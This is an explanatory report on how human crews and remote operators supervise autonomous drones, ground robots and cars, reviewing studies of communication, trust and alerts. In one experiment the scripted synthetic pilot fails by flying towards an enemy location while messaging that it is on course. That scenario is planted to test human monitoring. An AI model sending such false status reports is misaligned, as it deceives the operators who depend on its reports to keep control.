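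A remote operator is less able than a driver in the car to recover from a late warning. On the two mornings when the Mountain View driver corrected Autopilot, he had his hands on the wheel and could feel the car move. A remote operator would have neither advantage and would be watching delayed video.

Drivers also face personal danger, which remote operators don't, but this doesn't always keep them attentive. The Mountain View driver risked his life at a junction he knew to be dangerous, and others have apparently slept at the wheel with their children in the car. Remote operators are always at work, where an employer can ban phones and review recordings. The NTSB considers strict company policies an effective way to reduce distracted driving. It found that the Mountain View driver's employer, Apple, had no policy on using phones at the wheel.

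Professional operators could also have far more training than the hour and a half that Mueller and colleagues' participants received, including practice at spotting planted faults. That should help them recognise faults they would otherwise miss. It would be less help to someone like the Mountain View driver, who had already recognised the fault and corrected it twice.

The lockout is the hardest part to copy for remote operation, because a driver who loses Autosteer can still steer by hand, while locking out a remote operator leaves nobody in charge of the vehicle. The vehicle would have to wait in a safe state until a colleague took over, and the colleague would need to know what it had been doing.

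## Voice and text in simulated drone crews

How well a colleague can step in, or spot a problem first, depends on what crew members tell each other. Researchers at Arizona State University have studied this in a simulated drone control room. Most of the crews described here typed their messages, so the results are mainly about what people share and when, and less about speech.

### Three people and one drone

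In the simulator, a crew of three flies one drone and photographs targets on the ground. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each target. The pilot sets the drone's speed and altitude. The photographer sets the camera and compares each picture with a folder of good examples. Each crew member has two screens showing information that the others lack.

Nobody can get a good photograph alone. The researchers divide the necessary exchange into information, negotiation and feedback. With invented numbers, it might go like this:

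1. The navigator tells the pilot that the next target is a bridge, and that the drone must stay between 1,000 and 2,000 feet there.
2. The photographer asks for 1,500 feet to suit the camera's zoom, and the pilot agrees because this is within the limits.
3. The photographer takes the picture, checks it and tells the others that it is good, so the pilot can fly on.

If the navigator sends the first message late, the drone may arrive before the pilot knows how high to fly. If the photographer forgets the last message, the pilot doesn't know whether to leave or go round again.

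A mission lasts 40 minutes and usually has 11 to 13 targets. The crew starts with 1,000 points for each target and loses one point for every second the drone spends close to it, and another 200 if it misses the photograph. A crew that photographs a target after 90 seconds scores 910 for it. The researchers also plant problems and count how many the crew solves in time.

### What a second person can catch

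If the pilot's altitude reading freezes, nothing on the pilot's screen looks wrong. The photographer may notice that the pictures are at the wrong scale, and the navigator may have another reading to compare it with. A single operator with all three sets of screens would have the same information, but might not be looking at the right one when the error showed.

A second person helps less when both depend on the same display. If two operators each miss 10 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, the pair misses 1 per cent. But if half the faults appear only on a shared display, and the operators always catch or miss those together, the pair misses 5.5 per cent (half of 10 plus half of 1).

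Talking also takes time and interrupts the listener, who can miss the message if busy. A written message stays on the screen, but typing it occupies the sender's hands and eyes.

Few experiments have isolated the difference between voice and text. In a simulation of air battle management, people handled sudden, urgent events better by voice, and planned missions better when they had an archive of information to consult. In a team version of capture the flag, groups of three performed equally well with text, voice or both. These results give designers some reason to prefer voice for emergencies, but little reason to expect it to improve everything a crew does.

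### A computer program as the pilot

The Arizona State researchers ran three experiments on crews with a synthetic pilot, a computer program that does the pilot's job and exchanges messages with the other two crew members. All three experiments used typed chat.

The first study had no such program. A randomly chosen participant flew the drone in every crew, but the researchers told some navigators and photographers that their pilot was synthetic. This belief alone changed how they worked with the pilot. Their crews planned less, made more suggestions to the pilot and handled targets less efficiently, but they also liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload.

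The second experiment compared three kinds of pilot: a real program, an untrained participant, and a trained researcher who asked for information and passed it on at the right moment. Ten crews worked with each kind.

| Pilot | Efficiency at targets | Planted problems solved | Pattern of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained researcher | Best | Most | Moderately regular |
| Untrained participant | Middle | Fewer | Irregular |
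| Program | Worst | Fewer | Rigid |

The program could communicate and identify the information it needed for its own job, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed. Its human teammates came to behave similarly, asking for information more often than they volunteered it. Crews with a human pilot did the opposite.

The researchers measured the pattern of messages by recording whether each crew member had written anything in each minute, then calculating how much of the record consisted of repeated sequences. The figure was 52 per cent in one crew with the program, 47 per cent in one with the trained researcher and 34 per cent in one with the untrained participant. They concluded that good crews are neither too rigid nor too erratic. However, the program's crews tended to score as more rigid when all three members were silent, so part of what the researchers call rigid coordination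 may be a lack of communication.

In the third experiment, a trained researcher imitated the program's way of communicating, and crews flew ten missions over two sessions. The researchers introduced three kinds of problems: automation failures, in which a display gave wrong information or none; autonomy failures, in which the synthetic pilot behaved wrongly; and cyber-attacks, in which an outsider interfered with the drone.

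Crews solved more automation failures as they gained experience, but fewer autonomy failures, even though their performance at targets improved. They may have come to rely on the pilot and stopped checking it, or the later failures may have been harder. Crews did poorly against the cyber-attack, but it came only in the tenth and busiest mission, so the study can't separate the difficulty of recognising an attack from the effect of the heavier workload.

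One unsuccessful crew shows how three people can fail to catch a problem. Its members wrote to each other more than usual during the automation failure, which they solved. During the autonomy failure, the navigator sent no messages. During the cyber-attack, the photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed or had not noticed that anything was wrong.

### Training people to share or to doubt

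If one member's habits spread to the rest of a crew, a synthetic pilot with good habits might improve everyone's. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, with 30 crews in the same simulator. In each crew, two participants served as navigator and photographer, and a researcher in another room played the synthetic pilot from a script. The crews again communicated by text.

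All crews had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten crews received coordination training, in which the slides encouraged them to share information and the pilot set an example during practice by waiting only 20 seconds before sending or requesting essential information, compared with 60 seconds for the other crews. After practice, the pilot went back to its normal script.

Another ten crews received trust-calibration training. The slides warned participants that the pilot was "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and that they would have to be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to answer, and the experimenter prompted participants to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. The remaining ten crews received ordinary training as a control.

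Every crew then flew five missions, with failures in the last four. In the autonomy failures, the pilot kept asking for information it already had, flew at the wrong speed and altitude, or headed for an enemy location while sending messages that it was on course. In the automation failures, crew members lost flight data, could not send messages to the pilot, or saw all their screens go dark. Crews had five and a half to ten minutes to recover from each failure and get a good photograph.

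| Measure | Coordination training, compared with control | Trust-calibration training, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures solved | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Autonomy failures solved | More | No improvement |
| Efficiency at targets | Higher | No significant difference |
| Information volunteered, relative to information requested | Higher | No significant difference |
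| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher |

Coordination training helped crews with autonomy failures, but neither it nor trust-calibration training helped with automation failures. Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with automation failures and trust-calibration training to help with autonomy failures. They suggest that automation failures required crews to find new routes for their messages, such as asking the navigator to pass on what the photographer could no longer send, whereas the training had only made them quicker at their usual exchange.

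The result for autonomy failures is encouraging, but each crew faced only three. The efficiency analysis seems to have treated hundreds of target scores as largely independent, although they came from only 30 crews. Scores from the same crew tend to be similar, so this would make the difference between the training groups look more certain than it is.

The trust results are harder to interpret. Crews with trust-calibration training trusted the pilot about as much after its failures as before, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the training had given the crews realistic expectations. But the groups differed significantly only after the last mission, so there is little evidence that the training had lowered trust at the start. Continued trust after a hijacking and two other failures could also be over-trust. On a fuller questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill,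 the groups did not differ significantly.

Crews trained in coordination trusted the pilot less than crews trained in trust calibration did, and they solved more of its failures than the control crews did. Crews had few ways to act on their trust, because only the pilot could fly the simulated drone. A person who distrusts a real vehicle may be able to take control or stop it, so calibrated trust could matter more with real vehicles.

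### Volunteering information and trusting a teammate

A crew member who gives a colleague useful information before being asked has probably been following that colleague's work. *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) examined whether such messages go together with trust. It appears to be another analysis of the same 30 crews that Johnson and colleagues studied, so it is not independent confirmation.

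People volunteered more information during the four missions with failures than during the trouble-free first mission. The increase was significant for every pairing except photographer to pilot. Practice could explain some of the increase, since the trouble-free mission always came first.

Trust in the pilot fell in the missions with failures. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that trust between the two humans tended to rise, so volunteering information was associated with trust between people but not with trust in the machine. However, they also report that the navigator trusted the photographer significantly more in the first mission than after the failures, which is not entirely consistent with that conclusion.

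The navigator sent the pilot more unprompted information than anyone else sent or received, even as trust in the pilot declined. The pilot needed this information to fly, so the number of messages was a poor guide to how much the navigator trusted the pilot. A supervisor who inferred a crew's trust from its chat log could therefore be badly wrong.

The synthetic pilot's script did not allow it to volunteer information, so the experiment can't show whether people would trust a more forthcoming machine. It also can't show whether sharing information builds trust between people or whether people share more with those they already trust. The researchers add that some of the messages may have been reactions to a visible problem rather than anticipation of one.

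### When the machine speaks

Spoken reports from a vehicle raise different questions from speech between two operators. The voice may make the vehicle seem more competent than it is, and the reports may drown out the operator's instructions.

*Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface* (Bogg, 2021) reports three experiments with an air traffic control simulator. The first compared spoken and written messages from a software agent at four levels of automation, from manual control to supervision. The second had participants speak to the agent. Bogg named it after *shisa kanko*, the Japanese railway practice of pointing at a signal and calling out what it shows. The third added the agent's reasons to its spoken messages.

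Bogg concludes that a spoken interface can improve performance, decisions and the sense of working as a team. A human voice also encouraged people to adopt the agent's recommendations, which helps only if the recommendations are right. When the agent gave its reasons, people did not over-trust it or behave unsafely. The US Army's convoy experiment gives this some support, because people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions when written messages included a reason.

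Participants in the experiments scored unusually low on situation awareness, even though they made good decisions. Bogg measured awareness with a standard method that stops the simulation and asks participants what is going on, and suspects that the method is at fault. But people would produce the same results if they followed good advice without understanding the situation, in which case a persuasive voice would help only as long as the advice was right.

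When vehicles give their reasons aloud, it takes time, and a person supervising several may have to listen to them all. Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, tested the effect with 45 people and a fishing game modelled on the work of a US Navy patrol aircraft. Participants worked with five talking drones, three that reported on the fish and two that they directed by voice.

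A drone that had run out of the right bait reported "Error" to one group of participants, "Error, Deployment" to a second, and "Error, Deployment, out of spotted bait" to a third. Participants who received the most detail reported a significantly higher workload than those who received the least, but they did not catch fish significantly more accurately, understand the situation better or trust the drones more. The researchers think the constant stream of long messages left participants waiting for a gap to give an order.

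Longer spoken messages can leave little silence between reports. At 2.5 words a second, a six-word message takes 2.4 seconds and a one-word message takes 0.4. If each of five drones reports every 15 seconds, six-word messages fill 80 per cent of the time and one-word messages fill 13 per cent. Written reasons did not increase overall workload in the Army's experiments, so the problem may be speech rather than detail. Bond and colleagues could not test this because they had no group that received the same detail only in writing.

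The researchers also let 19 participants write their own voice commands, while the other 26 learned a fixed set. Those who wrote their own commands fished more accurately, made fewer speech errors and asked for fewer reminders. They may have learned how the drones worked by writing the commands. But the researchers excluded six people from this group, and none from the other, because of technical problems, which could have made the group look better than it was.

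These experiments suggest that a drone could be designed to speak only when it has a problem or a recommendation, giving a short reason, and to leave routine status reports on the screen. Neither Bogg nor Bond and colleagues tested this arrangement with someone remotely piloting real vehicles.

### One operator or several

An additional crew member can help keep watch but must also be kept informed. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) compared single operators with teams controlling the same number of simulated aircraft. Experienced military drone operators watched a building, reported vehicles entering and leaving, and tracked suspicious ones.

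Some of the single operators, but none of the teams, had software aids that could, for example, make a camera visit a list of points or make one aircraft's camera follow another's.

| Arrangement | Departing vehicles missed | Vehicles reported more than once | Time for the mission to settle down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, two aircraft | 2% | 5% | 6 min |
| One operator with aids, two aircraft | 3% | 5% | 2 min |
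| Two operators, two aircraft | 2% | 15% | 10 min |
| One operator with aids, three aircraft | 3% | 8% | 3.5 min |
| Three operators, three aircraft | 1% | 25% | 13 min |

With two aircraft, pairs of operators missed about as many vehicles as single operators, took longer to settle down and reported more vehicles twice. The pairs described the mission as calm to the point of boredom, while single operators found it challenging but manageable. With three aircraft, the team performed significantly better overall, even though only the single operators had software aids. Coordination was still a major difficulty for the team, which reported a quarter of vehicles more than once and took 13 minutes to settle down.

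With four aircraft, neither arrangement worked well. Single operators felt lost among four video feeds, and some ignored at least one of them. The teams of four talked constantly, took a long time to coordinate and made many duplicate reports.

The duplicates suggest that operators did not know what their colleagues had already done. Keeping everyone informed takes more time as the team grows. If each person speaks for 15 seconds a minute on a shared channel, two people use half the minute and four use all of it. Porat and colleagues concluded that teams need rules or tools for working together. One tool they developed shows which aircraft has the best view of a target, so operators can see when to switch without discussing it.

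These comparisons involved only six operators with two aircraft, eight with three and five with four. The researchers did not compare speech with text, so the results concern the burden of coordination, not the value of either channel.

Dividing the work by type may help more than dividing it by vehicle. In another experiment, Porat and colleagues had operators drive a ground robot along a border fence at 7 kilometres per hour while looking for obstacles and for hazards on the fence.

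| Arrangement | Time to identify an obstacle | Obstacles missed | Time to identify a hazard on the fence | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person drives, another watches | 4 s | 3% | 3 s | 2% |
| One person does both | 7 s | 6% | 9 s | 5% |
| One person only watches, with five robots | 5 s | 4% | 4.5 s | 3% |

Two people did better than one because neither had to switch between driving and watching. One person could watch five robots almost as well as one robot if they did not also have to drive. But the robot could not stop until the watcher had told the driver about a hazard and the driver had reacted. At 7 kilometres per hour, the robot travels only about 2 metres during each second of delay, but someone watching a faster vehicle would need their own stop button. Only three people took part in each of the two arrangements without a separate driver, so the exact figures are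 uncertain.

Porat and colleagues found that a single operator tends to do better than a team when the tasks are similar or the observed areas overlap, and that a team tends to do better in most other cases. Two people watching the same building have to keep track of each other's work, while a driver and a watcher can mostly work independently.

### The crash near Nogales

A second person can also check a critical step when control changes hands. A Predator B drone crashed near Nogales, Arizona, after a missed check of this kind, though the case does not test voice communication. According to the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), a synopsis of the official investigation, the drone crashed at about 3.50 a.m. on 25 April 2006 during a surveillance mission for US Customs and Border Protection. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

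The control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a camera operator, typically a Border Patrol agent, worked at the other. According to a copy of the investigators' text in Aviation Accident Summaries, their levers looked the same but could do different things, depending on which console controlled the aircraft.

During the flight, the pilot's console locked up, and the pilot switched control to the second console. According to *Brave New World Still Human* (2007), which relays a Washington Post account of the investigation, the pilot did not follow a checklist that required the engine controls on the two consoles to match. The second console's controls were in the fuel shut-off position, so the engine stopped when control switched over.

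The pilot did not understand why the aircraft was descending, and turned off the ground link to trigger an automatic emergency procedure. That would usually be a sensible response to a control problem, but the procedure could not restore the fuel, and the pilot still did not know the cause.

In its finding of probable cause, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. Customs and Border Protection had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. The NTSB also cited repeated, unresolved console lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and the operator's inadequate oversight of its drone programme.

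An instructor might have read out the checklist and asked the pilot to confirm each lever's position, or might have been as preoccupied with the frozen console as the pilot was. The pilot could also have compared the levers alone, and a designer could have made the software block the transfer of control until they matched.

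## Army crews operating a ground robot

Two crews operated the US Army's Wingman robot, a Humvee with nobody aboard, on a range at Fort Benning, Georgia, from 22 to 26 October 2018. They were the first service personnel to operate it, and they used it to take a standard gunnery test. The robot's failures were unplanned, whereas in most of the experiments on drone crews, researchers made the equipment fail. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) collects the crews' comments and lists what went wrong.

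### Five seats and one robot

One crew came from the Army and the other from the Marines. Each controlled the robot from a second Humvee with five seats.

| Crew member | Job | Had the shared display? |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Decided what the crew should do and authorised it | Yes |
| Robot's driver | Steered the robot with a gamepad, or set waypoints for it to follow | Yes |
| Equipment operator | Aimed and operated the robot's equipment by remote control | Yes |
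| Sensor operator | Found objects and measured their distance with a long-range sensor | No |
| Driver of the crewed vehicle | Drove the Humvee carrying the crew | No |

An engineer from the development team drove the crewed vehicle for both crews, so only four people in each crew were trying out the system. This may have made coordination look easier than it would be for a crew without an engineer.

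The shared display was a touchscreen with a map, live camera pictures and alerts. A typical task went like this:

1. The commander told the robot's driver where to put the robot.
2. The sensor operator found an object and measured its distance, which put a symbol on everyone's map.
3. The commander checked the camera pictures, decided what the object was and gave a spoken order.
4. The equipment operator carried out the order.
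5. The commander judged the result and told the crew whether to repeat the action.

As under management by consent, the robot could not complete a task unless the commander gave an order and the equipment operator acted. But the crew had only 50 seconds to act once a target appeared, and the evaluators scored them on timing and communication as well as results.

### What the crews reported

Crew members had no trouble hearing or understanding each other, but they asked for more practice in crew communication. They also wanted to stay together throughout training, even for lessons about a single role, so that each would know what the others needed.

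In one of the Marines' runs, for example, the commander told the robot's driver to move to a position from which the equipment operator could not turn far enough to the left, and the crew had to repeat the task. The driver received the order, but the commander had not allowed for what the equipment operator needed.

Of the 32 problems the researchers listed, 24 were technical errors, such as frozen video or lost control of the equipment, four concerned team coordination, and the rest concerned usability or training.

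The crews reported no information overload and asked for more information. The sensor operators wanted a display of their own, because without one they had to come back inside the vehicle for directions. They also could not mark an object as friendly or hostile, even though they were often the first to see it. The commander had to do this through several menus.

The displays had faults too. The real robot's waypoints appeared in the wrong place on the map, and a software bug made the sensors' coverage areas look too large. Crews found it hard to draw a route on a touchscreen in a moving vehicle, and the commander's screen sometimes failed to register touches in cool weather. A misplaced symbol on a shared map can mislead three people at once, so they might not discover the error by talking to each other.

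Several crew members said they trusted the robot less after losing the link to it. The error message for a lost link did not include instructions. The engineers planned to add an instruction to wait for the system to reconnect. Crews also asked for the map to show the link's range, which was about a kilometre. The robot's software could support set policies for a lost link, but Wingman was not using them.

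The crews also felt unsafe because the equipment was unreliable. The robot's drivers often had so little to do that they could have taken on more tasks. The light workload may not have made them safer, as one driver nearly hit a safety vehicle while reversing with the controls at their most sensitive setting.

Yet the crews did not distrust automation in general. In the simulator they had used a feature that automatically turned the equipment towards a chosen object, and both crews wanted it on the real robot. The engineers had left it off there because a technical problem made it point inaccurately, so the crews' good opinion of it came from a simulator in which it worked better. Two participants also warned that too much practice on a single scenario could make a crew overconfident.

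### Two crews with different histories

The Army crew scored higher than the Marines in all seven pairs of runs. In the last practice run of the week, the Army crew scored 677 out of 700 and the Marines scored 579. The scores don't show why, but how the crews talked is one possible reason.

AFCEA's *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems* quotes Anthony Baker, an Army researcher who transcribed the speech of a Soldier crew and a Marine crew at Fort Benning, apparently the same two crews. In the Army crew, exchanges between the commander and the equipment operator made up almost half of the speech, and the commander and the sensor operator never spoke to each other. In the Marine crew, exchanges between the commander and the equipment operator made up about 35 per cent, and the rest was spread more evenly.

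Copying the Army crew's pattern might not help other crews. All four Soldiers had already qualified on a similar test, while the Marines knew the task less well. Baker suggests that the Marines talked more widely because they were still working out what to do. Both listed failures of the robot's link also happened to the Marines. With only one crew of each kind, nobody can separate the effect of speech from the effects of experience, equipment faults and individual differences.

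Using speech to warn of trouble during a mission would be harder still. Baker notes that voice recognition works best with one person speaking clearly in a quiet room, but people in a noisy vehicle use jargon and talk over each other. Researchers often have to wait for a transcript before analysing what a crew said.

### Good scores and low trust at Fort Carson

Two years later, a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, controlled several robots from inside modified armoured vehicles. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for four robot crews on seven tasks each. The crews reached the qualifying standard on 23 of the 28 tasks. Three crews scored 600 or more out of 700, and the least experienced crew scored 299.

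The people who had operated the robots nevertheless gave them poor ratings.

| Average rating | Robot's driver | Equipment operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in cameras and other awareness aids (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The robot is intelligent (1 to 7) | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| The robot is safe (1 to 7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| The robot is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The robot is capable of autonomy (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

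Both roles' ratings were below 4, the neutral point on the seven-point scales, on every question. Individual answers varied widely, especially about the awareness aids.

The scores do not prove that the robots deserved more trust, because soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and a good score may reflect their own skill. They were slow to adopt the automation even after substantial training, but the robot had a speed limit when it drove itself, so a crew short of time had a good reason to drive it manually.

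The equipment operators' low opinion of the robot's self-driving is more puzzling, because they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced them. If so, crew members who coordinate by voice can pass on distrust as well as useful warnings. The crew can check a driver's report that the robot has just left its path, but general complaints about the robot may discourage them from using a function that works.

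The researchers also counted words by type in transcripts of four runs. Words about perception, such as "look", "heard" and "saw", made up about 6 to 8 per cent of the speech in most runs and about 4 per cent in the run with the lowest score. The average for ordinary speech and writing is about 2.7 per cent. Members of better crews may have kept each other informed about what they could see, or they may have found more targets and so had more to talk about. Four runs are too few to show which explanation is right, and telling a weak crew to use more of these words would probably not help.

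### Why measures of trust disagree

A crew can score well and still report little trust, so Army researchers have looked for measures that show what is happening during a mission. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) tried several of these measures at once in the Wingman simulator. The final data came from 12 pairs of cadets at the US Military Academy. One cadet drove the robot and the other operated its equipment, while a retired Army gunnery expert from the research team acted as commander.

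After five minutes' training and a practice run, each pair completed two exercises of five tasks. The time limit was 100 seconds per target in the first exercise and 50 in the second. The measures gave different answers about which cadet had the harder job:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Workload on the NASA-TLX form | Higher for the equipment operator |
| Anxiety, depression and hostility on a questionnaire | Higher for the equipment operator |
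| Heart rate | Higher for the robot's driver |
| Skin conductance, a sign of arousal | Higher for the robot's driver in training, similar in the exercises |
| Trust in the automation | No significant difference |

Schaefer and colleagues interpret the driver's higher heart rate as a sign of alertness and mental burden, but they also suggest that the driver's face may have shown little emotion because the job was so undemanding. Both may be partly true, since watching for trouble can be tense even when there is little to do. A designer therefore cannot use heart rate alone to decide whether to give the driver more work or less.

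Speech and scores also gave conflicting evidence about whether the crews improved. On the first task of each exercise, the average time from noticing a target to acting on it fell from about 38 seconds to 21, but overall scores did not change significantly. Practice probably made the crews faster, but the 50-second limit would also have removed the longest times from the second exercise.

The wrist sensors were also a problem, because wrist movement disturbs their readings. The researchers trained software to judge from three seconds of sensor data whether a cadet was dealing with a target. The best version was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It used the motion of the equipment operator's wrist, so it may have detected use of the controls rather than the operator's state of mind.

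The U.S. Army's announcement, *research suggests soldiers ai are trusting one another*, says more confidently that crew members and artificial agents "demonstrated trust and cohesion". The cadets reported fairly high trust, but nobody measured any trust by the software, and the study was meant to explore possible measures.

Trust in a teammate and trust in a machine may have different physical signs. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, analysed data from seven Soldiers who controlled a simulated crewed vehicle and two robots over two weeks. The intervals between Soldiers' heartbeats varied more when they trusted their teammates more, but less when they rated the system as more trustworthy. A monitor that treated steady intervals as a sign of falling trust would therefore misread trust in the system.

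Speech was also hard to interpret. The researchers expected Soldiers with higher trust to sound more positive, but higher trust in teammates was associated with more negative language and more words. Crowell and colleagues suggest that people may have felt freer to complain to teammates they trusted.

All of these relationships were weak, and the team examined about 300 variables. Even if none were related to trust, testing each once at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce about 15 false positives. When the researchers applied a stricter threshold in one part of the analysis, no single bodily measure was significantly related to trust in teammates. Some relationships with trust in automation remained significant, but they came from only seven people.

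Trust is also hard to measure by questionnaire. In the same study, ratings of trust in automation were almost unrelated to ratings of distrust. A Soldier could find a system dependable and still be wary of it, which a single score running from distrust to trust would hide. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, another Army team, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), surveyed Soldiers about autonomous systems with a questionnaire written for the purpose. After analysing which answers went together, they concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust. Some of its items were confusing or combined two questions.

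### When trust is already low

Low trust is under-trust only if the machine is more reliable than its users believe. The Wingman crews had seen the link fail and the equipment malfunction, so much of their distrust may have been accurate. At Fort Carson, Soldiers were reluctant to use the automation after substantial training, and the equipment operators had a poor opinion of self-driving they had not used. These cases are more likely to be under-trust, but neither is conclusive because the researchers did not compare the ratings with how reliable each function was.

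Still, a designer cannot assume that everyone who supervises a new robot trusts it too much. Suppose a driver is so suspicious of a robot that they check its camera picture every 10 seconds. A 30-second autonomy timeout would not make them check more often, but they would have to renew permission at least twice a minute. The Wingman drivers had time for this, but a commander who was also reading the map, checking two camera pictures and giving orders might not.

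The timeout could also make the distrust worse. If the driver forgot to renew it, the robot would stop, and the rest of the crew might think the link had been lost again. A message explaining why the robot stopped and how to restart it would help. For a crew like Wingman's, repairing the link and the map would probably improve safety more than any reminder to be careful.

The same crew might need the timeout later, if the engineers fixed the faults and the robot then ran for months without trouble. Its operators could begin to neglect it, as people did in the convoy experiments and other laboratory studies. A trust rating from the first week with a prototype would not predict this neglect, so the developers would have to measure trust again and record how often operators checked the robot.

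## Clocks on the remote operator's screen

An operator who has grown used to a reliable vehicle may stop watching its video closely but still notice a changing number. A countdown to a handover and an elapsed-time display, such as a stopwatch showing how long a car has been stationary, can both draw attention to a neglected vehicle, but they affect the operator's decisions differently.

### What each clock adds

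Suppose an operator supervises three delivery robots. Robot A will reach the end of its mapped route in 40 seconds, and somebody will then have to drive it. Robot B has stood at a crossing for 15 seconds, and robot C has stood outside a shop for 90 seconds. A countdown for A lets the operator plan the next half-minute. The elapsed times for B and C give the operator a reason to check C first, but they don't show whether either robot needs help.

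The countdown might also lead the operator to leave A until the last moment. If taking over normally takes 10 seconds, the operator can sensibly spend the first 30 on the other robots. But if this takeover takes 15 seconds, the operator finishes 5 seconds late. The operator may also rush a decision that needs more thought as the countdown nears zero. How much this matters depends on what happens at zero, since the system acts when a veto window ends but the vehicle stops when an autonomy timeout ends.

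An elapsed-time display has no zero, so the operator has to decide when the number has become too large. That depends on how long ordinary stops last. Let *s* be the share of stops in which the vehicle is stuck until somebody helps, *m* the average length of an ordinary stop and *t* the time on the clock. If an ordinary stop is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted, the probability that a vehicle still standing at time *t* is stuck is:

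*P*(stuck) = *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*^(−*t*/*m*))

The table assumes that the vehicle is stuck in one stop out of ten, and that ordinary stops average 20 seconds at traffic lights and 45 seconds when passengers get in or out.

| Time on the clock | Chance that the vehicle is stuck, at traffic lights | Chance that the vehicle is stuck, with passengers getting in or out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10% | 10% |
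| 10 seconds | 15% | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 33% | 18% |
| 60 seconds | 69% | 30% |
| 90 seconds | 91% | 45% |

Calling for help whenever the clock reaches a minute would usually be right at traffic lights but wrong at passenger stops, so the clock is much more useful to an operator who also knows why the vehicle has stopped.

### The Coventry experiment

Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University gave remote operators both pieces of information in the experiment reported in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026). Each of the 24 participants watched videos of simulated cars driving around Coventry in four 15-minute trials, with fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars. The cars often stopped, for about 20 seconds on average, and the participant had to decide whether to assign a stopped car to a separate remote driver.

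Some stops, which the researchers called "call dilemmas", were designed to make participants intervene and lasted 51 seconds on average. In some of these, the car asked for help. In others, it stayed put after the lights had changed, could not get through a blocked junction, or stopped without giving a reason. The remaining stops were distractors, such as a normal wait at a red light, and participants were supposed to leave those cars alone.

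Each car's video had a coloured border, a text message giving the reason for any stop, and a stopwatch showing how long the car had been stopped. The border turned amber after the car had been stationary for 10 seconds. The researchers intended this to alert participants to a car that might be stuck, and expected people to miss more problems without it.

To test this, the researchers left out the amber alert for the last stop of one car in each trial. Every participant so had four long stops without the alert, of which two were call dilemmas and two were distractors. The stopwatch kept running during all four.

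Participants intervened significantly more often without the alert, both in call dilemmas (*p* = 0.004) and in distractors of similar length (*p* = 0.002). So the alert prevented some unnecessary interventions, as the paper's subtitle says, but also some that the researchers had wanted.

Bogg and Birrell argue that people feel a growing urge to intervene when a car is standing still, and that the alert reduced this urge by suggesting that the car was aware of its situation. A simpler explanation is that the instructions defined amber to mean that the car had stopped but its software expected the stop to be temporary. Participants who left an amber car alone were doing what the colour code implied, even though the researchers had also meant amber as a warning.

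Participants had seen other cars turn amber after 10 seconds, so they may have thought that a car that stood for 50 seconds without changing colour had a fault. If so, the experiment shows how people respond when an expected signal fails to appear, and people who had never had an amber alert might behave differently.

Another problem is that the stop without an alert was always the chosen car's last, so participants had more practice by then and perhaps less patience. If they became more willing to intervene as each trial went on, some of the increase would have occurred even with the alert in place. Each participant also had only two stops of each kind, so their intervention rate without the alert could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

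The researchers recommend that a car confirm when it is performing as expected and send no message when it is uncertain. This might lead to better decisions in a simulator where messages always work. On a real console, however, a missing message could also mean a lost link or a broken display. It would be safer to show a message that the software cannot determine why the car has stopped, and the experiment's red border already did something similar.

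### Is the timer essential?

Bogg and Birrell conclude that the timer and the text messages are "essential" to help remote operators decide. The experiment cannot show this for the timer, because every participant had it for every stop. They might have decided just as well without it, or better.

Their main evidence is that participants were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still. The correlation was strong (*r* = 0.828), but it could have arisen without a stopwatch, because people can see when a car has not moved for a while. Longer stops also give people more time to intervene. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) gives the average response time as 13 seconds. Stops for pedestrians averaged 12.3 seconds, so many must have ended before a typical participant would have responded. Call dilemmas were also longer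 than most distractors by design, so including them in the calculation would strengthen the correlation.

Participants said they valued the timer, and one named the reason for the stop and "how long it had been stopped for" as the two main indicators. But the car's message had the strongest effect on what people did. Participants intervened 92 per cent of the time when the message requested it, and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not.

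The timer may even have caused some mistakes. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came at passenger stops, which also lasted longest.

| Reason for the stop | Share of all unnecessary interventions | Average length of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 s |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 s |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 s |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 s |

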